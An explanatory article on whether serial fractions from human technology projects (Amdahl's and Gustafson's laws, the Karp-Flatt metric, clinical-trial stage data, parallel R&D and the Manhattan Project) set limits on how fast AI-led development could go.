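# Whether serial fractions measured in human technology projects transfer to AI-led development

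## Serial fractions, Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

The serial fraction of a project is the share of its original duration that added workers or faster thinking would not shorten under the given plan. The idea comes from computer engineering, where it describes the part of a program that extra processors do not speed up. Some people who forecast the effects of AI take a kind of human project, such as developing a drug or an airliner, estimate the share of its time spent on things like growing cells, building prototypes and waiting for regulators, and treat that share as a limit on AI. By this reasoning, if the share is a tenth, AI could finish the same project at most ten times faster. Transfer means applying a serial fraction measured in a human-led project to an AI-led one, in which AI systems do most of the planning, design and analysis, whoever or whatever does the physical work. Whether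 this is sound depends on why each part of the human-led project took as long as it did, and informed people disagree about that.

Some think past projects took as long as they did mostly because skilled human thought was scarce. The research group Forethought argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited technological progress. It grants that some experiments have to run one after another, but expects that if thought were abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing and analysing the experiments that remain. Others think physical and institutional stages limit how fast a project can go under any plan. A stage is a part of a project with its own duration, such as design, experiment, production or approval. Duraisamy (2025), an engineer who studies turbulence,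 writes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that some progress is "fundamentally rate-limited by the universe". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, even if those systems come to improve themselves. The research institute Epoch AI remarked in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that almost nobody was working this question out for particular technologies.

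### Amdahl's law

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the ceiling with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes but leaves the hour in the shop unchanged. The trip now takes 72 minutes, so the speed-up, the old duration divided by the new one, is 2.5. An infinitely fast car would raise it only to 3.

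In general, let a job take one unit of time with one worker. A share s of that time consists of steps that must follow one another, and N workers can split the rest evenly. With N workers the job takes s + (1 − s)/N, which gives

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. This is Amdahl's law. The same formula covers faster thinking if N is the factor by which the quick part of the work speeds up.

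| Serial fraction s | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Ceiling 1/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a job is serial, 10 workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one worker, and 1,000 workers finish it 9.9 times as fast.

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the argument in a short conference paper with no equations. Amdahl (1967) reported that "housekeeping", the moving and managing of data, had accounted for about 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The work appeared to him to be sequential. He thought a dedicated special-purpose setting might halve it but was highly improbable to cut it by a factor of three, so this overhead alone would limit throughput to five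 to seven times the sequential rate. The later formula roughly reproduces his range, giving limits of 5 for a serial fraction of 0.20 and 7.5 for 0.133. The measured 40 percent would have given a limit of only 2.5, so Amdahl had adjusted the fraction for a different setting before using it. In defending the single fast processor, he also remarked that it is hard to foresee how engineers will overcome a bottleneck, because an easy one would already have been removed, but that they had overcome the earlier ones.

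Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, explained the law in terms of the order in which steps must run. A program cannot add two numbers before it has computed both, so its longest sequential path sets its shortest possible running time. The counterpart in a project is the critical path, the longest chain of stages that must follow one another.

The formula gives very different maximum speedups for different fields of research and engineering. Duraisamy supposes that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what slows commercial aviation. The other 70 percent is building prototypes, physical testing, regulation, supply chains, retraining pilots and replacing fleets, so the maximum speedup is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times. For pure mathematics he supposes 90 percent, which gives a maximum of ten times. These shares are illustrative guesses, and he concedes that the calculation assumes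 they stay fixed as intelligence grows.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, worked through a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. Thinking takes 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, including 3 months of biological processes that can't be sped up, such as cell growth or tumour progression. They assumed that advanced AI would speed up the thinking a hundredfold and the compressible laboratory work 25-fold. The project would then take 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up against a ceiling of 36/3 = 12. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers they surveyed thought the assumed factor for running experiments was too high. A smaller factor, N in Amdahl's law, would lower the speed-up but not the ceiling. The ceiling depends on the 3 months, which Hebenstreit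 and colleagues estimated for present research methods, setting aside changes such as replacing biological experiments with simulations.

### Gustafson's law

By the 1980s Amdahl's law was widely accepted in computing, and its implications were discouraging for anyone building machines with hundreds of processors. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor. Denning pointed out that betting against such a speedup is the same as assuming that practical programs are at least 0.5% serial. Three researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico collected the money in March 1988.

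Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs calculated the stress in a beam, a wave passing around baffles and an unstable fluid flow, and he gave their serial shares as 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 for those shares and 1,024 processors.

Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone outside academic research takes a problem of fixed size and runs it on bigger and bigger machines. Engineers who get a bigger machine refine the grid or add time steps until the run again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The part of the work that processors can share grows with the machine. The time for loading the program, starting up and reading data in and out does not. So he turned the calculation round, using a formula that his Sandia colleague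 E. Barsis had suggested. Start from the run on N processors, let it take one unit of time, and call its serial share s′. A single processor would need s′ for the serial part and N(1 − s′) for everything else. The ratio of the two durations is

scaled speed-up = s′ + N(1 − s′) = N + (1 − N)s′.

With N = 1,024 processors, a serial share of 0.4 percent gives a speedup of 1,020 and a share of 0.8 percent gives 1,016, in line with what Gustafson reported. Under Gustafson's law, the work done in a fixed time can grow almost in proportion to the number of workers, if they can share the added work.

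The team's full paper, *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988), is more instructive than the headline numbers because it includes results for both fixed and growing problem sizes. With the problem size fixed, 1,024 processors were 502 to 637 times as fast as one, and the serial fraction was between 0.0006 and 0.001. When the problem grew with the machine, the speed-up rose to between 1,009 and 1,020, and the equivalent serial fraction fell to between 3 and 10 parts per million. Changing only the size of the task, on the same machine and with the same applications, reduced the fraction by a factor of roughly a hundred.

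Communication accounts for much of that fall. If engineers spread a problem small enough for one processor over all 1,024, each processor holds about 50 variables. The team estimated that each processor then computes for 6 milliseconds and spends about 4 milliseconds exchanging data with its neighbours, an overhead of about 40 percent. A larger problem gives every processor far more to do between exchanges. The speed-ups for the largest problems are less direct evidence, though, because nobody could time those problems on a single processor. At full size, the wave program needed 340 megabytes for its data, and each processor had half a megabyte. The team therefore calculated the single-processor time in the scaled speed-up from measured idle and communication time.

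Denning cautioned that doubling the work does not necessarily double the size of the problem. If the work rises with the square of the problem's size, a problem twice as large needs four times the processors. Denning also noted that the Sandia problems suited the method unusually well, because each point on a grid communicated only with its neighbours. In image processing, by contrast, where one phase finds local contours and the next joins them, processors whose part of the picture contains few features stand idle in the second phase.

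What separates the two laws is the goal. Sun, Chen and Byna, in *Scalable Computing in the Multicore Era*, make this explicit with a formula in which the divisible work grows by a factor G:

speed-up = (s + (1 − s)G) / (s + (1 − s)G/N).

Amdahl's law is the case where G = 1 and the task stays the same size, and Gustafson's law is the case where G = N and the task grows in proportion to the workforce. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies these ideas to AI, treating the novel part of a task as its serial fraction and Gustafson's law as the argument for using AI agents to do more routine work in the same time. A high scaled speed-up doesn't show when a particular reactor or vaccine will be ready, because that goal is fixed.

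### Two shares of two different runs

Within days of the Sandia team's award, major newspapers ran stories suggesting that the team had disproved a basic law of computing. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two laws are the same, and that they appear to conflict because they divide the same serial time by different totals. Amdahl's s is the serial time as a share of the one-worker run, while Gustafson's s′ is the serial time as a share of the N-worker run. Because the N-worker run is shorter, s′ is larger than s.

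His example uses ten processors and a run in which 60 percent of the elapsed time is serial. Suppose the run takes 10 seconds, 6 of them serial and 4 parallel. One processor would need 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds. The speed-up is therefore 46/10 = 4.6, which is what Gustafson's formula gives for s′ = 0.6 and N = 10. Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6 when it is used with the serial share of the one-processor run, which is 6/46, or 0.13. The two laws appear to disagree only if 0.6 is put into Amdahl's formula instead, which gives 1.6.

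The conversion in general is

s = s′ / (s′ + (1 − s′)N).

The denominator is the one-worker duration, measured in units of the N-worker run. Substituting this s into Amdahl's formula gives Gustafson's for any s′ and N. The conversion turns Gustafson's 0.4 to 0.8 percent into 0.0004 to 0.0008 percent, or 4 to 8 parts per million, which fits the range in the Sandia team's full paper.

The algebra is enough to describe any single run, but forecasts depend on which share stays constant as the workforce grows, and the algebra can't determine that. With 100 processors, Shi's 46-second job takes 6.4 seconds, a speed-up of 7.2, and s′ rises from 0.6 to 0.94. Adding more processors can never raise the speed-up above 46/6, or about 7.7. Holding s′ at 0.6 gives a speed-up of 40.6, but for a larger job that would take one processor 406 seconds. This is why Shi warned that Gustafson's version creates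 an illusion of unlimited speed-up.

The same mistake is easy to make with projects. In the example from Hebenstreit and colleagues, the 3 months of biology are 8.3 percent of the original 36 months and 83 percent of the accelerated 3.6. The first share limits the total speedup to a factor of 12. The second gives a limit of 1.2, which is correct only for any further speedup after AI has shortened the other stages. A statement that "83 percent of the project is biology" would mean little without specifying whether it refers to the original or the accelerated project. Shi advised using durations instead of percentages, which suits projects well because the biology still takes 3 months when the other stages shrink.

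### The same procedure with the same steps

Shi also points out that the one-worker run and the N-worker run must carry out the same total number of steps on the same input, a condition that users of the law often neglect. If dividing the work also reduces it, comparing the two durations mixes the effect of the added workers with the effect of a better procedure.

Sorting is his main example. Some simple methods need about n² comparisons to put n items in order, so a list of 1,000 items takes about a million. Splitting it into ten lists of 100 reduces this to about 10,000 comparisons per list, or 100,000 for all ten, plus at most another 9,000 or so to merge them. If ten workers each sorted one short list and one worker then merged them, they would finish in the time of about 19,000 comparisons, some 53 times faster than the original. A speedup larger than the number of workers does not violate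 Amdahl's law here, because part of it comes from the change in procedure. A single worker using the same procedure would need only about 109,000 comparisons, a ninefold gain. The extra workers contribute the remaining factor of just under six.

Shi called these algorithms "non-structure persistent" and argued that they are common and include algorithms for many hard search problems. He proposed comparing the parallel run with the best one-worker procedure, which removes the surplus. He admitted that this is awkward in practice because the best procedure can change with the input.

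The surplus matters to forecasters because they want to know when a technology will arrive, whether it comes sooner because more minds worked on the old plan or because someone found a plan with fewer steps. Amdahl's law covers only the first kind of gain. A speedup ceiling of 12 derived from an old project therefore doesn't account for how a different series of experiments, or a different design, would have changed that ceiling.

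### Why transfer needs an argument

A measured serial fraction therefore depends on the plan, and it also depends on the workforce. A debate about AI research shows how much the workforce matters. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises a forecast called *AI 2027*, in which AI eventually speeds up AI research by factors above 1,000. In the discussion below the essay, its author supposed that such research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the workload, and that AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the workload, so progress can speed up at most a hundredfold. A commenter replied that the AI systems in the forecast are 30 times faster as well as 30 times more numerous. If they are only as good as people at those ten activities, and adding more workers doesn't help, they still finish them 30 times sooner, which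 raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. A larger team can't shorten a chain of reasoning that one person must follow from start to end, but a faster thinker can. The author answered that speed helps little where the AI is not competent, for instance if it chooses experiments badly.

Another commenter asked whether the law might work in AI's favour, since the slowest steps in human research may be the ones that people are especially bad at. The author replied that the law is not symmetric, because excellence at most steps cannot make up for one slow step. Both remarks seem right, so a serial fraction measured in human projects can be too high for AI-led ones if the old delays came from human weaknesses that AI lacks, or too low if AI is slow at something that people did without noticing, or needs humans to check it.

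Better tools can also change the serial fraction. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run the tests in parallel, and better robots might let them rebuild the factory much more quickly. Trammell's ceiling is real, but it applies to today's tools. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a related argument that the shopping trip is too gloomy a picture of research, because very fast thinkers would notice that waiting for experimental results was their main bottleneck and could work on reducing it.

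Old fractions may still be useful, but anyone who applies one to AI-led work assumes that the goal, the procedure and the reasons for each delay will stay the same, and has to defend that assumption for each stage. Two answers in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues show that this can be much easier for some stages than for others. One researcher named a study of an effect three months after an intervention. As long as that is the question, the study will take three months no matter who does the work. Another researcher said that nothing could change the speed of peer review, but one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite put the review process at 17 weeks, and reviewers spend only about six hours on each review.

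## Measuring a project's serial fraction and finding what set each stage's length

### Adding up the critical path

Measuring a project's serial fraction means adding up the calendar time of the stages on its critical path, including time when nobody is working, rather than the hours worked.

The lecture slides *Parallel Programming and Heterogeneous Computing* (Plauth, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) show a program as 18 operations, with an arrow wherever one operation needs another's result. One processor needs 18 steps. The longest chain of arrows passes through nine operations, so no number of processors can finish in fewer than nine steps, and the speed-up cannot exceed 2. In another example, eight separate tasks take 44 units of time in total. Three processors finish them in 15 units and five finish them in 9. Eight processors are no faster than five, because the longest task takes 9 units.

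A project's serial fraction can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in calendar time or hours worked. Suppose a project takes ten years: 3 years of design, then 3 of experiment, 2.5 of building a plant and starting production, and 1.5 of approval. If AI cut the design time to nothing and changed nothing else, the project would still take seven years. The serial fraction is therefore 0.7, and faster design alone can speed up the project by a factor of at most 10/7, or 1.43. If the designers had put in 60 percent of all the hours worked, someone counting hours would put the serial fraction at 0.4 and overestimate the maximum speed-up as 2.5.

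Some estimates of these shares use the right unit but aren't based on measurements. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of a research project's timeline, so even a hundredfold speed-up of those tasks would save less than 5 percent of the project's time. The arithmetic is right, but the other 95 percent includes analysing data and editing text, which Blekhman also lists among the tasks that AI automates.

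When stages overlap, a project can have a different critical path for each result, so which path to measure depends on the result the forecaster cares about. In a trial of talking therapy for psychosis, *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms*, the researchers planned to start analysing the main outcomes in November 2010, the same month a two-year follow-up began. A faster analysis would bring the main results forward but not the long-term ones.

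### Inferring the fraction from a speeded-up project

A forecaster without a breakdown by stage can sometimes work backwards from a project that somebody has speeded up. Alan Karp, who had offered the $100 prize, and Horace Flatt introduced the method for computers in *Measuring parallel processor performance* (1990). It is Amdahl's law rearranged. If N times the workers finish the job S times as fast, the law gives 1/S = e + (1 − e)/N, and solving for the serial fraction e gives

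e = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

This is the Karp–Flatt metric. For the Sandia team's fixed-size speed-ups of 502 and 637 on 1,024 processors, it gives serial fractions of 0.001 and 0.0006, the same as the team reported. In the invented project, ten times as many designers, if they could share the work perfectly, would cut design from 3 years to 0.3 and the whole project from 10 years to 7.3. The speed-up would be 1.37 and e would be 0.7, which matches the critical-path count.

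Suppose a firm puts ten times the staff on a project and finishes it three times as fast. Then e = (0.333 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.26. On a later project of the same kind, it uses a hundred times the original staff and finishes five times as fast, so e = (0.2 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.19. The two values cannot both be the serial fraction of one fixed plan. If the true value were 0.26, a hundred times the staff would have given a speed-up of 3.75 instead of 5, and no number of staff could have given more than 3.9.

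If e changes, the simple law does not fit. When e falls, something besides the headcount has probably changed. The larger team may have bought better equipment or found a shorter procedure, which violates Shi's condition that both runs follow the same steps. Plauth and colleagues interpret a falling value as a sign that a job scales well. That benefits the firm, but a forecaster can't set a fixed limit on speedup, because nobody knows what e would be with a thousand times the staff.

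When e rises as processors are added, the cause is usually overhead. The University of Notre Dame's *Lecture 5* compares two programs that both run 4.71 times as fast on eight processors as on one. In the first, e is 0.1 for every number of processors from two to eight, so a tenth of the work is sequential. In the second, e rises from 0.07 to 0.1 as processors are added, because they spend more time on communication and duplicated work. In a project, the equivalent overhead would be meetings and handovers. A single comparison cannot distinguish the two cases, and for most technologies even one comparison is hard to find.

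Few of the existing comparisons isolate the effect of adding people. A government in a hurry tends to add money and relax rules as well as hire staff, and attributing the whole speed-up to the staff makes e too low. The measured e can also be too high for AI, because faster thinking shortens some work that extra people cannot.

### Finding what set a stage's length

Neither method shows why a stage took as long as it did. In the invented project, the three years of experiment might have been spent entirely on waiting for animals to age, or three months might have gone to that and 33 months to waiting for a microscope. Both versions add three years to the critical path, but AI would affect them very differently.

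Most delays come from one of four causes, or from a mixture of them.

| What set the length | What the stage was waiting for | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce thought | A design, a decision, an expert's attention | More or faster thinking |
| Scarce money or equipment | Funds, a machine, a building | Spending, or a plan that needs less |
| A physical process | Growth, healing, wear, ageing | A different experiment or technology |
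| A rule | A permit, a signature, a set period | A change of rule or of authority |

Comparing how long the same stage took in different places helps identify what set its length. If a richer laboratory did the same biology in half the time, biology did not set the length. If the fast cases are all in one country, a rule or a way of organising the work is the likelier cause. A stage that has taken equally long everywhere may have a physical limit, but equal times don't establish one, because every team may have had the same shortage of skilled people.

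Waiting time within a stage is also informative if one finds out what people were waiting for. A manuscript in peer review spends most of its time waiting for a few hours of an expert's attention. The shortage of expert attention therefore accounts for much of the stage's length, though someone classifying stages quickly would attribute it to rules because journals require review.

The last check is whether the stage would have been shorter if the team had known at the start which designs would fail and which measurements it would need. Subtracting the false starts from the stage's length leaves the time that better planning could not have saved with the same equipment and rules. That time is a lower limit for the stage, and a forecast should lie above it, because even a very clever planner can learn some things only by trying them.

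### A clinical trial in four stages

Clinical trials suit this test because thousands of them pass through much the same stages. *Care cascade structural intervention versus standard of care*, the protocol of an HIV trial in China, allows about 14 months for preparation, 9 for enrolling patients, 12 for follow-up and 12 for analysis and reporting, a total of 47 months. The maximum speed-up depends heavily on which of these stages one treats as fixed.

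| Stages treated as fixed | Months | Serial fraction | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, recruitment and follow-up | 35 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Recruitment and follow-up | 21 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Follow-up only | 12 | 0.26 | 3.9 |

The 14 months of start-up covered ethics approval at several institutions, assessing and choosing hospitals, and training staff. Little of this is a physical process. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018) describes a survey by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development in which choosing and starting up sites took an average of 31.4 weeks for mid- and late-stage trials, a month longer than ten years earlier. Respondents attributed 61 percent of this time to start-up activities such as negotiating contracts and budgets.

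A better comparison is FAITH, a hip-fracture trial that ran in several countries at once. *Central coordination as an alternative for local coordination* reports a median of 41 days from ethics approval to the actual start in Dutch hospitals and 232 days in Canadian ones. The trial was the same, so the medicine can't explain the difference, but the way the hospitals organised the work might, since the Dutch ones used central coordination.

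Recruitment is harder to classify. *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials* (Welsh, Lu and colleagues, 2018) examined 341 trials that six leading medical journals published in 2015. Enrolment took a median of 26.2 months, and the middle half of the trials took between 14 and 42 months. Trials with at least one author from private industry enrolled 566 days faster, after adjustment for funding source and length of follow-up. That suggests money and organisation matter, though companies may also choose trials that are easier to fill. In FAITH, hospitals in all three countries saw similar total numbers of patients each month, but most of the North American sites did not enrol them. A Dutch site enrolled 1.03 patients a month, against 0.31 in the United States and 0.14 in Canada.

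Other trials do run short of patients. The psychosis researchers had to extend recruitment because too few people at some centres would consent. Recruitment took 34 months and each participant's treatment and follow-up lasted 33, so the trial ran for 67 months from the first patient's entry to the last patient's exit. Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019*, found that average recruitment time for industry's late-stage trials rose from 13 months in 2008–2011 to 18 months in 2016–2019. The median number of sites per trial grew by about half in the later part of that period, but this did not reverse the trend. The paper points to the need for more narrowly defined groups of patients. That need is partly biological, since some drugs only suit some people, and partly a choice by the trial's designers.

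Recruitment hasn't become quicker since then. IQVIA, which sells data and services to drug developers, reports in *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) that median recruitment time passed 16 months in 2025, largely because cancer trials made up more of the total.

Follow-up is the stage whose length is most plausibly set by physical limits, and Welsh and colleagues call it a fixed constraint, but it explains less of the total delay than one might expect. They measured the age of each trial's data from the midpoint of data collection to publication. The median age was 40.1 months for trials that followed patients for more than a year and 30.6 months for trials with less than a month of follow-up.

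The length of follow-up also depends on what researchers want to observe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that a better drug does not make a trial quicker, and her example of osteoporosis is persuasive. Researchers have an unusually reliable rat model of the disease, and 83.7 percent of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8 percent across all diseases. Those trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough to occur.

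Measuring bone density would give an answer sooner than counting fractures. Teslo reports that qualifying it as a substitute took 12 years, and she blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory pathway more than any gap in the science. The length of a trial therefore depends both on how soon fractures or changes in density appear in the body and on which of the two a regulator accepts.

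Analysis and reporting seem to be the stages most limited by scarce thought. Welsh and colleagues found a median of 14.8 months between the end of data collection and publication, but in the ten trials with the freshest data, most of them on hepatitis C or Ebola, the gap was between two weeks and six months. For 33 papers from one large trial, *Processes to manage analyses and publications* reports a median of 5 months for data analysis, 3 for drafting, and 7 from internal review to a journal's acceptance. These papers shared the equivalent of four full-time statisticians, so some of the five months was probably spent waiting for a statistician.

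For the HIV trial, the ceiling of 1.3 is hard to defend as a natural limit, but it may still be a fair forecast for AI that works inside today's hospitals and contracts. One recent estimate of the time AI saves in that setting is about 10 weeks in the development of a cancer drug. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports the estimate, which comes from a Tufts center analysis of a trial-monitoring AI agent sold by Medable. The agent saved the time by speeding up enrolment, reducing site visits and letting researchers finalise their data earlier. Ten weeks is about 2 percent of a drug's whole clinical programme, which Applied Clinical Trials (2026) puts at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024.

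A programme also includes time between trials, which adding up the four stages of each trial would miss. IQVIA's *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025) found that these gaps typically added 17 months to a drug's development in 2024, down from a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022. They lengthened by 3 months in the following year's data, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The 15-month drop between 2022 and 2024 shows that the length of these gaps is not physically fixed.

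### The Lucas critique

Much of a trial's length depends on decisions such as how many sites to open, how narrowly to define the patients, and how many statisticians to hire. People made those decisions when skilled thought was expensive, and might decide differently if it became cheap. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) gives the general form of this argument against transfer, in response to a similar problem with economists' forecasting models.

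The models that Robert Lucas criticised described an economy by an equation of the form

next state = F(present state, policy, a, random shocks),

where a stands for a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they changed the policy term and left a alone. Lucas objected that a summarises how people behave, and that people choose their behaviour in the light of what they expect policy to be. If λ describes the rule that a government follows, one should write a(λ). A government that changes its rule also changes a, and the old estimate no longer applies.

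Lucas's example of a tax credit for buying equipment shows how large the error can be. The standard estimates treated each change in the credit as permanent, but firms that know a credit is temporary hurry to buy while it lasts. With a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, he calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit has about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the factor was 4.5. He expected a somewhat smaller difference if firms take time to adjust.

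Managers of a technology project respond to the scarcity of analysis as those firms respond to the tax rule. A sponsor with four statisticians lets papers queue. If it had thousands of capable AI analysts, it would have no reason to, and it might also run a trial that needs far more analysis but saves a year of recruitment. If so, the old stage lengths reflect choices that were sensible when analysis was scarce.

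We can't tell from this argument which direction the change would go. In another of Lucas's examples, about household spending, the old method could overstate or understate a policy's effect, depending on the numbers. He also accepted that the old models forecast well over short periods, and said his objection seldom mattered there. Later researchers who looked for the shifts he predicted often failed to detect them, perhaps because the policy changes were modest. A measured fraction may therefore be reasonably accurate for a project in which AI helps with a few tasks. It deserves much less trust where AI does most of the planning, because that is a much bigger departure from the conditions in which the fraction was measured.

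Those who expect old limits to hold reply that some parameters do not depend on anyone's expectations. Lucas allows for this. In his model of inflation, a supplier sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell whether all prices are rising too. Its response is the product of β and R/(R + G). β reflects how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later, and Lucas expected it to be fairly stable. R is the variance of prices relative to one another, and G is the variance of the general price level, which rises when policy makes demand more erratic. If R and G are equal, the ratio is 1/2. If G then becomes four times as large, the ratio falls to 1/5, and the measured response drops by 60 percent although β has not changed.

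A serial fraction also mixes time that passes at the same rate whoever runs the project with time set by institutions and managers. In the HIV trial's 12/47, the 12 months come from a decision to observe patients for a year, while institutions and managers set most of the other 35. The 12 months can carry over to an AI-led trial of the same question, even if the fraction can't. Blekhman gives other examples of time that can carry over, such as growing cell lines and breeding mice, and notes that some disease models give a first useful reading only after the animals have aged. Faster analysis won't make mice age faster, but the number of generations a project must breed in sequence depends on its plan.

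## Rearranging the same stages: overlap, parallel attempts and larger teams

A project can finish sooner even if every stage takes as long as before. Managers can start a stage before the previous one has ended, try several methods at once, or begin production before anyone knows whether the product works. Any of these can shorten the critical path, and a serial fraction measured under the old order then no longer applies.

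### Starting the next stage early

In the invented ten-year project, the firm could build the plant and start production, which takes 2.5 years, during the 3 years of experiments. The plant then drops off the critical path and the project takes 7.5 years, a speed-up of 1.33. If AI also cut the 3 years of design to nothing, the project would take 4.5 years, which raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 1.43 under the old order, where seven years remained, to 10/4.5, or 2.2. This assumes the same experiment times and rules as before.

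The firm risks building a plant that it has to scrap. If the experiments succeed half the time, it will build an average of two plants for each one it uses. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, writes that a weapons developer can spend more to finish sooner by overlapping tests, running rival approaches side by side, or adding skilled staff, though with diminishing returns. Overlapping tests means starting a later one before the earlier one has yielded all its useful information, so some of the later work may need redoing. Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer that there was no trade-off between time and cost, and that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. That can be true of a project that drags on, because its overheads accumulate until it ends.

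### Trying several designs at once

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson, who had worked at the RAND Corporation, showed that trying several rival designs at once can be faster and cheaper than trying only one. In Nelson's example, as Scherer sets it out, an air force wants a new fighter aircraft and can't tell from the drawings which design is good. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 0.6 probability of being a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. An air force that builds several prototypes then develops a good one if any are good, and a poor one otherwise.

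With a single prototype, the expected duration is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. A second prototype costs $10 million, but it lowers the chance of having only poor designs from 0.6 to 0.36. This reduces the expected cost of the later work by $12 million, from $80 million to $68 million.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected duration (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 |
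| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 |

If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, building three prototypes at once is the best of the parallel plans. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the plan in the last row, in which the air force abandons a poor design and then tries another. That plan is the cheapest and the slowest, so finishing sooner does cost more.

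The expected duration never falls below 40 months, however many prototypes the air force builds, because even a good design needs 20 months of prototyping and 20 of further development. Parallel attempts therefore can't speed up the project by more than 58/40, or 1.45 times. A planner who could recognise a good design from the drawings would also take 40 months, but would need only one prototype and $60 million. Because parallel attempts substitute for foresight, an AI with much better foresight would, in this example, reduce a rich sponsor's costs more than the project's duration.

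Another of Scherer's examples shows how much more it can cost to finish sooner. Each project has a 5 percent chance of success, and the sponsor wants a 95 percent chance that at least one works. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and stops at the first success. On average the sponsor pays for 23 projects and waits 2.9 periods. Starting all 60 at once takes one period, and the sponsor pays for every project. If AI made each attempt very cheap, many more sponsors would start all 60, but attempts would become that cheap only if they consisted mostly of thought. Scherer also found that running projects one at a time becomes more attractive when lessons from finished projects help later ones.

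In an earlier RAND study, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel work when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, met the first two of those conditions but not the third. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is hard to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which engineers would have to make in a nuclear reactor. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes a review on 23 May 1942 that compared the reactor route with three ways of separating uranium. The reviewers could not identify a leading method and recommended developing all four towards pilot plants and full production planning.

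On 12 November the project's military committee cancelled the centrifuge, one of the separation methods, whose parts kept failing under vibration. It sent the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. Nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction. The team working on gaseous diffusion, which filters uranium gas through a barrier with microscopic holes, had no reliable barrier and had not produced any uranium-235. President Roosevelt gave final authorisation to build the bomb in December, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*.

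The first test explosion came on 16 July 1945, 32 months after the November meeting. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb hit Nagasaki on 9 August, so both routes succeeded within four weeks of each other. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the money of the time. The gaseous diffusion plant cost $512 million, the electromagnetic separation plant $478 million and the plutonium works at Hanford $390 million. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, and the separate research and development budget together made up less than 8 percent of the total.

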